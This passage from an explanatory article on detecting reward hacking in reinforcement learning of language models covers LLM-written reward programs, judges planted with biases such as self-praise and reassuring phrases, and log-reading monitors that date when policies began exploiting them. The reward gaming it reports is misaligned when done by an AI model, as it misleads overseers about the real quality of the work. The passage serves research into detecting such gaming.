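| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 60.5% | 51.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% | 53.6% | 43.0% | 46.1% |

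The potentials helped in all six comparisons, by 5.1 percentage points on average. The method also gave each step its own credit, while outcome-only training gave every step in an attempt the same credit, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from stopping the cancellation.

Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, trained a controller that decides when a language-model agent should search, check its work, revise or submit. They proved that a bonus for an action such as checking can change the best policy, while potentials that end at zero can't. They then set every potential to zero, keeping the guarantee but giving up the shaping signal, and trained the controller only on the quality of the finished task.

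## How can exploitation be noticed during training?

A critic's reward rises both when the agent gets better at its task and when it exploits the critic, so a developer who watches only the reward can't tell which is happening. Researchers could see PURE's late collapses and the robot's failure to assemble its nut only because they also tracked actual task success.

### A warning rule for reward code

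In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) turned this comparison into an automatic warning. In their main experiments, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote a short program that calculated the agent's reward during training. There was no learned critic, and the language model never graded the agent's behaviour live.

Such a program can still reward the wrong thing. In DoorKey-8×8, a larger version of the key-and-door puzzle, one program gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step, so 300 steps earned 6, while reaching the goal earned at most 1. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this *reward flooding*, which is a form of reward accumulation.

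To catch such programs early, they first trained each agent for 500 trial episodes. A warning appeared if

$$\text{mean shaped reward} > 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{success rate} < 0.2$$

The shaped reward here includes the task reward. If fewer than 20% of episodes succeed, the task reward adds less than 0.2 to the mean, so more than 0.3 must come from the program's bonuses. But those bonuses might reflect real progress. An agent that earns 0.3 for picking up the key and 0.3 for opening the door would trigger the warning even if it were close to learning the last part of the task.

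A second warning flagged bonuses as possibly too weak when the mean reward and the success rate were both below 0.1. The language model received its old program, the trial results and any warnings, and could revise the program up to three times. The agent then trained from scratch for 3,000 episodes.

In one case, the first program gave the agent a bonus of 0.01 per step for holding the key. The agent succeeded in 29% of trial episodes, which was too high to trigger the reward-flooding warning. The language model removed the bonus anyway, perhaps because its instructions always listed per-step bonuses as a common mistake. After further revisions, the agent's success rate reached 99%.

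### Did the warnings improve the rewards?

The table shows success rates at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

| Puzzle | Task reward only | Program written once | Program revised | Program written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

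Revision helped greatly on the first two puzzles, but on the other two the agent did best with no extra reward. The comparison also overstates the value of the warnings, because the language model didn't see the list of common mistakes when it wrote a program without revising it.

Wang and colleagues therefore tried giving less feedback. When the language model received only the trial results, success was 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding the list of common mistakes raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%. Adding the warnings as well raised them to 97.6% and 86.7%, but these last gains could be due to chance.

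A stricter test gave the language model the same full instructions and list from the start, then compared its first program with the revised one. Across three language models and two puzzles, the change in success ranged from −5.6 to +15.7 percentage points. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest gain was with Claude Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where success rose from 84.2% to 99.9%. With Haiku, choosing between candidate programs and revising the better one without warnings worked about as well, using the same number of calls and episodes. The warnings can identify a bad reward, but there is little evidence that they lead to better rewards than good instructions do.

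### False alarms

In a separate test with three runs per setting, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% when Wang and colleagues removed the reward-flooding warning. They suggest that false alarms had led to unnecessary revisions. But success fell to 18% when they removed a different warning, for stalled learning. That warning needs more than 1,000 trial episodes, so it could never have appeared in these runs. The drop must therefore come from variation between reruns, and the rise to 100% might too.

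Raising the reward cutoff from 0.3 to 0.5 and then 1.0 increased average success on the DoorKey-8×8 puzzle from 80% to 94% and then 99%, but reduced it on the KeyCorridor puzzle from 74% to 53% and then 48%. Each average comes from at most five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so these figures don't establish a best cutoff for either puzzle.

The clearest false alarms came from tasks with two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. These tasks have no pass-or-fail test, so the software recorded a success rate of zero even when the mean reward was around 2,000. The warning appeared after every trial, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

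Wang and colleagues replaced the rule for these robots with one that compared the average return in the first and second halves of the trial, and gave a warning if it fell by more than 10% or hardly changed. This ended the false alarms but didn't clearly improve the results. The new rule also can't detect successful exploitation, because the return of an agent that is exploiting its reward usually keeps rising.

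Low success can also mean that a bonus has too much weight. On the smaller DoorKey-5×5, agents with no extra reward succeeded 99.8% of the time. With the RND novelty bonus, success was 100% at a weight of 0.01, 14.8% at 0.1 and 4.5% at 0.5. A developer can check this by repeating a short run with a much smaller weight. If success recovers, the bonus was probably distracting the agent. On DoorKey-8×8, success was only 2.3% without the bonus and below 1% at all three weights, so too large a weight wasn't the main problem there.

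### Planting a known bias in a judge

With a real LLM judge, researchers rarely know exactly when exploitation begins, which makes it hard to test a method for detecting it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) gets around this with a judge whose bias the researchers chose themselves. One judge graded each response against a rubric. A second looked only for a planted feature, and the training reward was

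$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\,b$$

where *b* is 1 if the second judge found the feature and 0 if not. The four features were particular words, a rigid format, reassuring phrases and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions, which made eight runs.

Researchers dated the start of exploitation to the training step at which two measurements had both passed their thresholds. The first was the average gap between the training reward and the rubric score, where a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of responses earned the 0.5 bonus. The second was the share of high-scoring responses that contained the planted feature. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

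The policy exploited the judge in six of the eight runs. It did not exploit reassuring phrases in instruction following or the rigid format in health answers, possibly because it rarely produced those features there. The table shows when exploitation began in the other six runs, with the range across thresholds in brackets, and the start times estimated by two detectors.

| Task and planted feature | Exploitation began | Log-reading agent | Fixed monitor |
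|---|---|---|---|
| Health, reassuring phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| Health, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, rigid format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

Agents tended to exploit a feature sooner if it often appeared in good responses early in training. Self-praise was more common in poor responses at first, and agents began exploiting it last on both sets of tasks. The features exploited first may therefore be the hardest to distinguish from real improvement.

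Once exploitation began, it usually spread fast. In every run except the one with the rigid format, the feature became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. A developer who checks only every few hundred steps could miss the whole change.

### How the log-reading agent works

The log-reading agent is a language model with tools for searching and measuring training logs. It sees the prompts, responses, rubrics and training rewards, but not the separate rubric scores or the planted feature. It compares early responses with late ones to look for a habit that has become common, then measures how often it appears at different steps. It then examines the steps around the rise more closely.

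Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the rigid format, which spread gradually. The same underlying model was off by 33 steps on average when used as a general-purpose coding agent. The fixed monitor judged three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, without comparing one step with another. It missed half of the cases, and showing it the training reward as well didn't reduce the misses.

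An agent that skips the intermediate steps of a run can misjudge when exploitation began. An earlier version of the agent, which used a different language model, compared only the first and last steps and dated the start of the exploitation to step 631, although the exploitation had begun at step 116.

The agent can accurately estimate when exploitation starts and still misidentify the habit. With another underlying model, its estimate for self-praise in health answers was only one step off, but it described the problem as a formatting template. A developer who relied on that description might fix the wrong thing. The researchers tested the detectors only on the six runs with exploitation, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. They also ran the agent on logs from completed runs with a single planted bias, which is easier than monitoring a live run whose judge has many biases.

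### What to log

Together with the earlier cases, these experiments suggest four signals to record. Each can look different for reward accumulation and false positives.

| Signal | Reward accumulation | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's reward and independent success | Reward rises while success stalls or falls | The same pattern |
| Length | Episodes approach the step limit, or answers gain many steps | Apparent successes may become suspiciously short |
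| Repetition | The same rewarded event recurs within an episode | The same habit appears in answers to unrelated prompts |
| A judge not used in training | Helps if it grades the whole attempt | Rejects work that the training judge accepts |

For the robot in the locked room, the loop with the key would show up as 200-step episodes with 49 pickups each. Going behind the cupboard would show up as five-step episodes, when actually leaving the room takes 20 steps. A second judge that checked each pickup separately would correctly approve all 49, so to catch the loop it would have to check whether the robot had left the room.

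Response length alone can be a misleading sign of exploitation. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, average response length grew 4.1-fold with the weaker training judge and 2.8-fold with the stronger one. Scores on HealthBench, the outside benchmark, peaked at step 200 with the weaker judge and later lost a quarter of their gain, but held up with the stronger one. Longer answers are a reason to check for exploitation, but a fixed length limit might stop useful learning.

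Repetition counts catch only the kinds of repetition they are designed to detect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that tracking individual features such as length or formatting works for known weaknesses but can't keep up with new ones. It also finds that measuring KL divergence from the starting model is insufficient, because a policy can adopt a superficial trick, such as a flattering tone, while changing little overall.

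In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) recommend measuring the judge's false positives and missed successes on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. In one study they cite, the share of wrong answers a judge accepted rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing them became stronger. That study didn't involve reinforcement learning, but a judge's accuracy measured before training could become outdated in the same way. Gupta and Joshi also advise against treating *entropy*, the randomness of the policy's choices, as a sign of healthy training.

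### How independent is a second judge?

A second judge helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones, because their errors were correlated. In another study, policies trained with a reasoning model as the judge learned to write responses that also fooled the separate judge meant to measure true quality.

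Mahmoud and colleagues checked their three-model panel against medical and science experts. On a 0–100 score that equally weights recognising met and unmet criteria, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker training judge, scored 76.3 on medical questions and 74.5 on science, while GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger one, scored about 80 on both. Because the stronger judge is about as accurate as the panel members, the panel may be wrong when the two disagree. Requiring all three members to reject a criterion makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

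The developer also has to keep the second judge's score out of the reward, or the policy can learn to exploit that judge as well.

### When nothing can check success

When no program can measure success, people can read a small sample of the agent's work. If 20% of high-scoring answers contain an exploit that a reader would recognise, a random sample of 20 has about a 99% chance of including at least one. If only 1% contain it, the chance is 18%. Regular sampling is therefore a good way to notice an exploit once it has spread, but will often miss it at the start.

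A developer can also rewrite an answer without changing its content and have the critic score it again. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy, trained with a process reward model, that lost 43% of its reward gain when researchers rephrased its answers. A large drop suggests that the policy has learned wording that the critic rewards. The test wouldn't reveal a false claim that the critic scores highly however it is phrased.

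When a rubric exists, the policy's own probabilities offer another signal, which Mahmoud and colleagues call the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these answers with the rubric in the prompt (ℓ_with) and without it (ℓ_without):

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}$$

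If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric, the gap shrinks towards zero. If the gap stops shrinking while the judge's reward keeps rising, the extra reward may come from the judge's mistakes.

In all four of the main training runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97). It came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the weaker judge's reward kept rising until the end or close to it. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping when the gap was smallest would have given up at most 0.13% of the panel's best score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for choosing the step with the highest training reward, so the benefit was small. The gap also can't be used to detect what the rubric leaves out, because it compares the policy with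 answers written to satisfy that rubric.

None of these signals is reliable enough to change the reward automatically, as the two simulated robots showed. A developer can save the policy at regular intervals and pause training when a warning appears, then read high-scoring attempts from before, during and after the change that triggered it. If a new behavior explains the rise in reward, the developer can return to a version saved before that behavior spread.
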